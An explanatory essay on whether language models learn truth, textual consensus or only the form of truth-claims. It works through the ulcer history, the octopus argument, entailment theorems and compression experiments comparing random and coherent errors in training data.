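# Do Language Models Learn Truth or Only the Form of Truth-Claims?

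## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. The systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that have had a good deal of further training. They answer questions about medicine, law and physics, and the answers are often right. Researchers disagree about why. A model might have learned something about medicine itself, what people mostly write about medicine, or only how people sound when they write about it. The text alone is consistent with all three, because true and false claims look alike on the page. "Stress causes ulcers" and "bacteria cause ulcers" have the same grammatical structure, and either can appear in a textbook in equally confident wording.

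### How a model learns from text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In next-token prediction, the model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes rules for medicine or grammar into the network.

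Training happens in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network processes a very large corpus, and at each position the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the token that the author wrote there a little more probable. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe this as density estimation, which means approximating a probability distribution from samples of it. The samples here are texts, and they add that a large corpus inevitably contains errors and half-truths.

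Post-training starts from the pretrained weights and uses demonstrations of good answers, approval from people or other models, and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Kalai and colleagues say that several of these methods have reduced the conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that models repeat. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Pretraining therefore accounts for only part of what a current system has learned.

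### Why the best predictor matches the corpus

The pretraining algorithm needs a number to push down, and that number is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log q(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where q(x_t | x_<t) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, in view of all the tokens before it. A probability of 1 costs nothing. A probability near 0 costs a great deal.

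Now write p for the distribution the corpus comes from and q for the model's distribution, and average the loss over whole texts. *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) gives the short derivation:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{1}{q(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{1}{p(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_p\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p) is the entropy of the text. Writers can nearly always go on in more than one way, so any predictor remains somewhat uncertain about the next word, and *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that no model's loss can fall below this entropy on a large corpus. Training cannot change H(p), but it can reduce the other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the text. The divergence is never negative, and it is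 zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the probabilities of its corpus, and no term in the formula depends on whether a sentence is true.

A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 sentences in a corpus begin "The main cause of stomach ulcers is", and 97 continue with "acid" and 3 with "infection". A model that assigns these words probabilities of 97% and 3% has an average loss of about 0.13 at that point (using natural logarithms). A model that assigns 50% to each has a loss of 0.69. A model that assigns 3% to "acid" and 97% to "infection", the medically correct answer, has a loss of 3.40, and one that assigns 100% to "infection" has an infinite loss. When most writers are wrong and nothing in the context marks them as wrong, minimising the loss means favouring the false answer.

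That doesn't settle the matter, though. Real models only approximate the minimum. Kalai and colleagues note that an exact match would need prohibitively large training data, and they show that well-trained base models (models fresh from pretraining) will make some errors even if the corpus has none. More importantly, the minimum fixes a separate probability for each context. The likely next words after "Doctors wrongly believed for decades that ulcers came from" are different from those in a 1950 textbook. A model that predicts well in both places may benefit from some internal record of which claims are true, but the formula doesn't establish whether training produces one.

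### Truth, consensus and form

A statement is true if it describes things as they are, whatever anyone has written or believes. Textual consensus is the prevailing answer to a question in the training texts, whether right or wrong. Discourse structure is the recurring form of claims and arguments: tone, hedges, citations, connectives, and the order of premises, objections and conclusion. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026), a philosophical essay on language models, calls what models reproduce of this form the "visible morphology of accomplished reasoning" and lists definitions, distinctions, counterarguments and qualifications among its features.

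These usually travel together, so it helps to have a case where they part. Take a model trained only on medical texts from before 1980 and ask it what causes stomach ulcers. (The case is less fanciful than it sounds, since Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present a model trained only on text from before 1931.)

The true answer is mainly a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, which Barry Marshall and Robin Warren identified in 1982. When the Nobel Assembly (2005) awarded them its prize, it said the bacterium caused more than 90% of ulcers in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach, and up to 80% of those in the stomach. Anti-inflammatory drugs also cause ulcers, and *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years* attributes most of the ulcer emergencies that surgeons in the developed world still see to overuse of these drugs.

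Before 1980, the textual consensus was that acid and stress caused peptic ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the string "acid". Four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, only one of them in any detail. Doctors had been repeating "no acid, no ulcer" since 1910, and by the 1950s many of them attributed the disease to stress and an "ulcer type" of personality. According to the Nobel Assembly, stress and lifestyle were still the accepted causes in 1982.

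Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients in 1940, but their study was small and inconclusive. In 1954 Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria, but he had used a stain unsuited to finding them. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism*, a review of the bacterium's history, dates the first suggestion of a link with ulcers to Steer in 1975. In a pre-1980 corpus, the wrong explanation of ulcers would thus be common, and the right one, bacterial infection, would be very rare.

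Acid isn't an absurd answer, either. According to the view the Nobel Assembly reports, the infection raises acid production. Drugs that reduced acid did heal ulcers, though the ulcers came back. The old texts were consistently wrong about the underlying cause. Their doctrine was therefore a coherent error, meaning a falsehood produced by one consistent rule, whereas random error follows no predictable rule. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, found that this difference matters when models are trained on corpora that contradict themselves.

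### Three hypotheses about what the model learns

According to the truth hypothesis, a model forms some picture of how things are from its texts and uses that picture to answer questions. The strong version predicts that the pre-1980 model will name a bacterium. A weaker version predicts only that the model will give infection more weight than four papers in 162 would suggest.

If the model has learned textual consensus, its answer should be stress and acid however the question is worded, because the texts consistently favor that answer.

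The remaining possibility is that the model has learned form alone. It might then name either cause of ulcers, depending on chance or the phrasing of the question, and still sound like a textbook, with hedges and citations in the usual places. Something close to this happened when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong and all in the requested format. His birthday probably appears in very few texts, so the model had little consensus to learn and reproduced only the form of a date. The same model could well follow consensus on ulcers and form alone on obscure birthdays.

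In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue as strongly as anyone that language models do not learn truth. They start from the premise that a model learns only which tokens tend to follow which. They add that it draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, and that nothing inside it distinguishes the two. On this view, its output is accurate only when a probable continuation happens to be true or when some outside mechanism constrains it. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but they are still probabilities of which token comes next. Quattrociocchi et al. conclude that such systems "do not track truth conditions or causal structure".

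The claim that nothing inside the model marks the difference is empirical, and other researchers dispute it. Even if it is true, the argument doesn't show that models learn only form. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves hold that generation is drawn towards dominant frames and frequent associations. In the medical literature of 1950, the dominant explanation for ulcers was acid. A model of the kind they describe, trained on that literature, would reliably give the consensus answer, so it would have learned some of the content of medical claims as well as their form.

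The ulcer test is also lopsided. A single answer naming a bacterium could be luck, but if the model kept giving it under many rewordings, neither consensus nor form alone would easily explain it. If the model said stress and acid, that wouldn't rule out the truth hypothesis, because a careful reader with the same library might have reached the same conclusion in 1979. How careful that reader would have been is disputed. Šešelja and Straßer, whose work Radomski and colleagues draw on, argue that the bacterial hypothesis was worth pursuing in the 1950s and that replies to the main objections were already available. A fairer test would give the model Freedberg and Barron's findings, explain the problem with Palmer's stain, and see whether its answer changes.

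### Why refuting "form alone" leaves truth unproven

Language models that pass medical exams have learned more than form, since wrong answers would have been just as fluent as right ones. But passing doesn't show that they track truth, because examiners mark by the textbook, and on most questions the textbook and the truth agree. An examiner in 1979 would have given full marks for the answer that acid causes stomach ulcers, although we now know that H. pylori infection is a major cause. Only questions where the consensus is wrong, or where the texts have no settled view, can show whether a model tracks truth or the consensus.

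Post-training doesn't remove the problem. Raters in 1979 would have approved of the answer "stress and acid", making the model more likely to give it. Today's raters would train the model to name the bacterium instead, but that answer would come from the raters, so it wouldn't be evidence of what the model had learned from the old texts.

The same difficulty arises when researchers look inside the model. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, such as truth, from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied probes to simple true and false statements, but acknowledged that the method was controversial and that some earlier probes had failed to generalize in basic ways. A working probe would be evidence that models learn more than the form of truth-claims. Yet *Emergence of Linear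 Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) defines the "truth" that such studies find as "consistency with the majority of examples in the training data", which is very nearly the definition of textual consensus.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning text a model writes before its answer. A verifier is a procedure outside the model that checks an answer, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Krestnikov, for instance, runs a model's solutions through the algebra software SymPy. The ulcer question had no verifier of that kind and took biopsies, cultures and treatment trials to settle.

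### Three meanings of "converge"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "converge", which has at least three meanings in the claim that models converge on the truth.

According to *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), if training goes well, a model's probabilities converge to the "true distributions" as the training data grows, and its loss falls to the entropy of the data. "True" here means true to the text. More medical papers from before 1980 would bring a model's answers about ulcers closer to what doctors believed then.

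Progress during pretraining isn't smooth either. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested copies of two open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved at many points during pretraining. In one test they showed a model obvious truths and falsehoods with the correct labels, then asked it to judge surprising truths and popular misconceptions. The models switched back and forth between picking what is true and picking what sounds true, even while their loss looked stable. In another test, on sums where the answers in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3, the larger OLMo3 scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. These are toy tests, with prompts built to mislead. One of the surprising truths, that a day on Mercury is longer than its year, is also standard in astronomy books, so even consistent success on it would not show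 whether a model was tracking truth or consensus.

Another meaning concerns larger models. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a law in which the loss equals a floor plus whichever is larger of two terms:

$$L = H + \max\left(A N^{-\alpha},\; B D^{-\beta}\right)$$

N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights), D is the amount of data, and A, B, α and β are constants. Extra data helps very little if the model is too small, and extra parameters help very little if the data is too scarce. H is again an entropy, the lowest loss any predictor could reach on that text. Making a model larger therefore brings it closer to the same target, which is still the text. Wen and colleagues found that larger models were less influenced by shallow patterns but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

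The word can also mean that different models come to agree with each other. They can do so because they learned from the same texts, whether or not those texts are right, or because they talked to each other. For example, ten models trained on the same pre-1980 library could all give acid as the cause of stomach ulcers. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) studied groups of model agents discussing a logic puzzle about cards. When the researchers changed the puzzle so that a memorized answer no longer fitted, the agents still reached near-total agreement, but the answer they agreed on was mostly wrong.

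## Whether text alone can connect words to the world

The ulcer example assumes that a model's word "ulcer" refers to ulcers. A model that has processed only text has had no contact with a stomach, and some researchers doubt that its words refer to anything. If they don't, its sentences can hardly be true or false. Much of this debate goes back to Bender and Koller's (2020) argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

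### From form to meaning

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. By meaning, they mean the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is whatever the speaker uses it to get across. An expression also has a conventional meaning, the part that stays the same from one use to the next. Both connect language to something else. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, and a conventional meaning has to come with an interpretation, for instance a way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. The argument then runs:

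1. A language model's training data consists of form alone.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out that relation.
4. Therefore a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller support the premise about missing information with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

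The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't build one, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similarly worded messages. A accepts this because she assumes that whoever writes English means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't help because answering requires mapping words to things.

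Bender and Koller put A's question about a bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears. This is weak evidence against the prediction that a system that learns only form will eventually be exposed, because today's chatbots have also had post-training and often learn from images. It doesn't affect their claim about meaning, which is that even a perfect reply from the octopus would make sense only because A could make sense of it.

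They also give two examples that don't involve conversation. A model trained on every Java program on the code-sharing site GitHub, but never on a program's inputs and outputs, couldn't learn to run one. A model trained on English text and, separately, on unlabelled photos couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They admit that these tests are unfair, but say the unfairness shows what the data lacks. They also argue that more text wouldn't help, because people keep having new things to say and no stock of memorized replies could cover them all. This argument is stronger against a system that memorizes replies than against one that generalizes.

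Bender and Koller also warn against confusing a speaker's intent with the facts, because speakers can be mistaken or lie. A model that fully met their standard would correctly identify what doctors in 1950 meant by "acid causes ulcers", but it could still give the wrong cause of ulcers.

### What assertions can teach

Colleagues pointed out a gap in Bender and Koller's Java example. Public code contains unit tests, short checks that programmers write to confirm that their code works. The line "assert x == 3" checks that x equals 3 at that point, and most assertions hold, so the code contains hints about its own results. Bender and Koller grant this, but say that a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognize and interpret the tests. That would already give the learner some grounding, a connection between symbols and what they stand for.

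Ordinary text contains similar hints, because people mostly try to say true things. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner could learn from such hints. They gave it more help than any real corpus would. The learner can pick any two expressions and a context, and an oracle, an imaginary device that is never wrong, tells it whether the two have the same value in that context. The learner counts as understanding the language if it can represent every expression so that the representations show which expressions have the same value in any given context.

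If every expression has the same value wherever it can occur, the hints are enough for a learner to represent expressions with equal values in the same way. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" has the value 8 in every sum that contains it. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6" until it reaches "8", where the answer is yes. It does the same for "4+4" and also stops at "8", so it represents the two sums in the same way without being told what a number is.

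When the value of an expression can depend on its context, as the values of variables and pronouns do, the hints are not always enough. The proof uses a family of tiny programming languages that differ only in a hidden number m. Programs in these languages check whether some number n is less than m. In one of the languages m is infinite, so the answer is always yes. If the learner has asked about 5, 80 and 1,000 and the answer was yes each time, m could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. The learner can ask about larger numbers, but m could always be a finite number larger than any of them, so no finite set of questions can establish that m is infinite.

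The impossibility result is narrow. It uses a definition of understanding that allows no mistakes, and if n has an upper limit, the learner can find m quickly by halving the range with each question. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about English, though they expect it to be harder to learn than code. The obstacle to finding m also exists outside text. A programmer who ran the programs for 5, 80 and 1,000 and saw the results would know no more about m than the learner does, unless she could look m up.

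The positive result depends on an oracle that is always right. The medical literature of 1950 was not always right, and someone who consulted it about the cause of ulcers would have repeatedly found the same wrong answer, acid.

### Entailment from cooperative writers

A second result concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, asked whether this relation can be detected from the probabilities of texts. An ideal model is one whose probabilities exactly match those of its texts.

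They begin with a very simple kind of writer, who picks at random among the sentences she believes to be true. For texts by such writers, x entails y exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

that is, when a text is as likely to begin with x followed by y as with x twice.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows why. John has zero, one, two or three cats, and each number is equally common. Each writer knows how many he has. At every step, she chooses at random among her options: stopping, writing "John has at least one cat" if that is true, or writing "John has at least two cats" if that is true. The table gives the chance that her text begins with each pair of sentences.

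| John's cats | Writer's options | "two", "two" | "two", "one" | "one", "one" | "one", "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | "one", stop | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | "one", "two", stop | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | "one", "two", stop | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Average | | 8/144 | 8/144 | 17/144 | 8/144 |

After "John has at least two cats", the writer is as likely to add "John has at least one cat" as to repeat herself, so the first sentence entails the second. The second does not entail the first, because "at least one" twice has a probability of 17/144, while "at least one" followed by "at least two" has a probability of only 8/144. The probabilities differ because the writer can repeat "at least one" when John has only one cat, but cannot add "at least two". Someone who knew no English could infer the entailment from the frequencies.

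Real writers don't choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes more realistic ones. They weigh how much a sentence would tell the reader against how long or complicated it is, in line with the account of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice gave. For them, x entails y exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side measures how readily a writer adds y after x rather than stopping, and the right side how readily she writes y again after y. If the two are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself, which means that x had already told the reader everything in y.

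The theorem assumes that writers never waste words and that readers take in everything at once. It also requires accurate probabilities for texts that almost nobody writes, such as the same sentence twice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences in a corpus of about 10 billion, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, would be enough for four-word sentences. For ten-word sentences, the corpus would have to be about ten million times larger. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences that are not in its training data, but the usual training does little to make those estimates accurate for such rare repetitions.

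One assumption especially relevant to truth is that writers say what they believe, though the researchers note that these beliefs may be false. Sincere doctors writing in 1950 meet this condition. From their writings, an ideal model could work out that "stress causes every ulcer" entails "stress causes every ulcer in sailors" without coming any closer to knowing whether either claim was true.

The theorem had a test on real models two years later. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, computed the score for models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, on collections of sentence pairs with known entailment labels. On the general collections, the score picked out entailments better than chance and better than a baseline that used only sentence length, and models that predicted text better also did better here. But it worked the wrong way round. In theory,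 writers avoid a sentence that the reader can already infer, so it should be improbable. The models mostly made such sentences more probable. (Sentences with "and" and "or" were an exception and followed the theory.)

The reason may be that real writers state what their earlier sentences already entail more often than Gricean writers would. The researchers took six-sentence passages from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked how often the first five sentences entailed the sixth. They did in 0.24% of passages from Wikipedia and 1.88% of those in a news collection, compared with at most about 1 in 100,000 for Gricean writers. Some writers repeat themselves for emphasis, like the customer who found fruit in his beer and added "Not an orange- a lemon." Others sum up, or state the conclusion of an argument they have just given. This explanation is tentative, since errors in the models'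 own probabilities could also have reversed the score.

These results weaken the premise that form carries too little information, since real models pick up some relations between the meanings of sentences. Bender and Koller can accept this because they already allowed that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning, and entailment connects sentences to each other without connecting them to the things they describe.

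### Meaning as conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning must be a relation to something outside language. The word "justice" doesn't refer to any object, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" though none exists. They argue that reference explains little of the meaning even of words for ordinary objects. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and people would still call it a stamp if they paid for it and attached it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

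On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment, letters and delivery. People with those concepts wrote the training texts, so a model might recover the relations from those texts. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a text-only model reproduced much of the geometry of color, meaning which colors are close to which. They conclude that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but has other parts. In their view, how much of a concept a model has depends on its internal states and can't be determined from its training data alone.

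*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) is sympathetic to this approach but argues that even a theory of meaning based on inference must include some interaction with the world, such as learning to say "this is a cat" when a cat appears.

A concept's role also includes the mistakes of the theory behind it. In 1950, people linked ulcers to acid, stress and a type of personality, so a model that learned the concept's role perfectly would have learned those links too. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) raises a version of this concern when it says that models detect patterns in how people describe the world, but never patterns in the world itself. For ulcers before 1980, the two kinds of pattern did differ. They match in the paper's own example, since people describe Paris as the capital of France because it is.

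### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, accept that meaning requires reference but question whether the training data is only form. They ask the reader to imagine ants whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student, Luke, who reads that sentence in a short article and texts it to someone. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

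Luke has never met Peano, and the only substantial thing he believes about him is wrong. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano, because he picked it up from people whose use of it goes back, speaker by speaker, to the man himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they call an elm a beech. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The names in a model's training texts have the same kind of history, so when a model writes "Peano", the word may refer to him too, even though the model has no experience of him.

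Whether a model can use a name to refer then depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses that name, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. Membership may require at least a slight intention to use words as other speakers do. Small children have this intention and ants don't, but models are a hard case. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that isolation alone isn't the obstacle, using the example of Izzy, who from birth has known the outside world only as text on a screen and has learned to write back. Most people would say that Izzy's "Peano" refers to Peano. A sceptic could reply that Izzy, as a person, has intentions that a model may lack.

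This doesn't refute Bender and Koller directly, because they ask whether a model can *learn* how words relate to things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether its words *have* such a relation. A model's words could refer even if the model could never pick out what they refer to, just as Luke can refer to Peano without being able to pick him out of a crowd. The field was divided when these papers appeared. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

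### The comparison with testimony

People know their own date of birth because someone told them, and they know about the Andromeda galaxy and *Helicobacter pylori* in much the same way. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony. Because people can know things this way, a lack of first-hand contact seems a weak reason to deny that models know anything.

*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) replies that testimony involves a speaker who takes responsibility for an assertion and a hearer who trusts the speaker until a reason for doubt turns up. A model trained on the resulting texts takes no part in that exchange and, in the paper's words, inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The texts can still support what the model says, but only if corrections survive both data selection and training. The paper predicts that they often won't, and that a model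 will retain general patterns of talk better than it retains who made a claim, on what basis, and what others said against it.

The difference between people and text-only models is partly one of degree. Most people who know that bacteria cause ulcers couldn't say where they learned it, and they used to believe false claims that stress was the cause. But they can go back and ask about what they were told. A medical student who hears that a journal has withdrawn a study can discard what she learned from it, whereas a text-only model can be corrected only through more text.

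### Referring to things and being right about them

A system tracks the truth on a subject if its answers depend on the facts, so that it would usually have answered differently if the facts had been different. Luke refers to Peano but doesn't track the truth about him, because he would have repeated whatever the article said. A pocket calculator tracks the truth about multiplication, reliably giving 56 for 7 × 8, but philosophers can still dispute whether the "7" on its display refers to a number. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) draws on work by Coelho Mollo and Millière that likewise separates referential from epistemic grounding.

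The facts can influence a text-only model only through people. They affect what people observe, those observations affect what people write, and the model learns from the writing. Each step works for the capital of France. For ulcers before 1980, the first step failed because hardly anyone had found the bacteria that cause them. On Mandelkern and Linzen's account, a model trained on texts from that time could refer to ulcers even if nearly everything it said about their cause was wrong. A critic can therefore accept that models' words refer to things and still argue that the models are indifferent to truth.

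### What images, tools and measurements add

Many current systems learn from images as well as text, and can run programs or search the web, so the premise that training data is form alone is false for them. Bender and Koller accept that extra data could supply meaning, as far as it contains signs of what speakers intended, such as records of whether a conversation succeeded. People's approval of answers in post-training is plausibly a similar signal. Images have to be linked to the words, though, unlike the unlabelled pictures in the dog example. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on images and text match human judgments better than text-only models do, but that the models of 2022 still couldn't simulate how their own actions would change their surroundings. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues leave open how much several sources of information could achieve together.

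How much a tool adds depends on what it returns. Running a Java program yields its output, which the learner in Bender and Koller's example lacked. A web search mostly yields more testimony. A photograph of an ulcer shows damage to the stomach lining but not its cause, and if the caption reads "stress ulcer", it repeats the old doctrine that stress causes ulcers.

A measurement can depend on the facts without depending on anyone's opinion, but only if the instrument responds to the fact in question. Because Palmer's stain didn't respond to the bacteria, every slide would have supported the wrong answer, even though a model trained on his slides would have had a direct connection to real stomachs.

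## What predicting text rewards: truth, frequency or consistency

The pretraining loss has no term for truth, and the best predictor of a corpus repeats its errors as often as the writers made them. Training might still favor truth, because true answers tend to follow from a few rules while errors are unsystematic. If so, truth would be easier to compress than error, and a model under pressure to compress would learn it first.

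### The argument from compression

Any predictor can double as a compression program. If it gives a text the probability q, a suitable code can store that text in log₂(1/q) bits. A text with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a text with a probability of 1/16 takes four. Lowering the cross-entropy loss therefore also shortens the compressed corpus. The minimum description length principle, which goes back to Jorma Rissanen, applies this idea to theories. The best theory M of some data D is the one that minimizes

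$$L(M) + L(D \mid M)$$

where L(M) is the number of bits it takes to write down the theory, and L(D | M) is the number it takes to write down the data with the theory's help. A multiplication table with a million entries is a long theory. The rule for multiplying is a short one that yields every entry.

For a corpus that contains both true and false answers, the argument runs:

1. A model that learns to predict text learns, in effect, a short description of that text.
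2. True answers to related questions follow from a few rules, which the description has to include only once.
3. Errors follow no common rule, so the description has to store each one separately.
4. Therefore the model learns the rules behind the true answers and gives those answers more probability than false ones, even if both are equally common.

The first premise is only roughly right. The training algorithm lowers the loss of a network with a fixed number of weights, but it doesn't measure how long a description those weights amount to. The second and third premises are plausible for algebra but not for every subject. In medicine, for example, the rule "No acid, no ulcer" was very short but false.

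Even when all the premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose half the solutions in a corpus are right and the other half each contain one of eight equally common errors. The shortest code uses one bit to record whether a solution is right. The rules then determine a right answer, but a wrong one takes three more bits to identify which of the eight errors it contains. A right answer therefore takes one bit and a wrong one takes four, which correspond to probabilities of 1/2 and 1/16. The eight wrong answers together also have a probability of 1/2, so perfect compression would make right and wrong answers equally likely overall.

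If real models favor truth, it must be because they compress their training text imperfectly. For instance, a small model might learn the rules of algebra before it learns how often writers break them.

### Counting every wrong answer

Krestnikov tested this by training small language models from scratch. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one, so correct and wrong solutions were equally common and had the same format.

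The correct simplification of 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x is 2x + 15. In one corpus the errors were random, such as a slip in the last step that gives 2x + 11. In another the errors were coherent, meaning that one false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. For example, a rule that multiplies only the first term in a bracket turns 3 × (2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and gives 2x + 5 as the answer.

Researchers usually test for a preference for truth by pairing the right answer with one wrong answer and recording which the model gives the higher probability. A model can pass this test by only copying the frequencies of its corpus. If it gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and splits the other 0.5 evenly among N wrong answers, the right answer is more probable than each of them whenever N is at least two. With eight wrong answers, each has a probability of 0.0625. Krestnikov calls this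 mass splitting. Adding more kinds of error raises the score without making truth more probable overall.

To avoid the flaw, he listed every wrong answer that the error-making program could have produced, 12 per problem on average, and computed

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

With eight errors, the correct answer's share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 8 × 0.0625), or 50%. If it were compared with only one of those errors, its share would be 0.5 / 0.5625, or 89%. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% however many errors there are, so only a score above 50% is evidence that the model prefers the correct answer. The table gives averages over four training runs.

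| Parameters | Random errors: pairs won | Random errors: share against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Coherent errors: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 65.5% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 76.0% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 80.3% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 77.6% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model gave the correct answer 59.0% of the probability against random errors. This is nine points above the null, a real but modest preference for truth beyond what frequency predicts, whereas the pairwise test suggests 37 points. A second corpus, in which each text was either right or wrong and no problem appeared in both kinds, gave 59.4% at the same size, and the preference was already present at 12 million parameters.

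Despite their low shares, the smaller models did not necessarily prefer errors and could have slightly preferred truth. A weak model gives some probability to answers that nobody wrote, and the list of possible errors includes those answers. Krestnikov measured this effect by training models on a related corpus with no errors. The correct answers' share was 99.7% in the largest model and only 64.1% in the smallest.

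When the errors were coherent, the models showed no preference for truth at any size. The shares are slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, so these figures can't be distorted by probability being split among several wrong answers.

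Scattered errors in the training data can still help a user who sees only the model's top answer. Krestnikov had the models solve new problems and checked the results with SymPy. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, and models trained on coherent errors solved 35.5%. The right answer can be the most probable one simply because the wrong answers split the rest of the probability. A model could therefore be right fairly often without giving truth any extra weight.

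### Predictable errors and frequent errors

Scattered errors may be harder for a model to learn than consistent ones because the model can't predict them from the problem. Krestnikov tested this with larger models, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each wrong answer was the correct product plus one of ten numbers from a fixed table. In one corpus, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of the ten to add, so the model could learn to predict the error.

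In that corpus the correct answer's share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%, depending on model size. With random errors it was between 54.5% and 56.8%, and with a single coherent rule it stayed within one percentage point of 50%. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just below 50%. Krestnikov scored the random and table-based errors against the same list of wrong answers, about 17 per problem, so a difference in the number of possible errors can't explain the gap.

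At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still held 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the one wrong answer selected for the table. Its share fell below 50% only when the comparison included the other wrong answers on the list. This isn't enough to conclude that the models preferred the false answers. The models may have been less sure of the right answer, and we can't tell from the saved results which explanation is correct.

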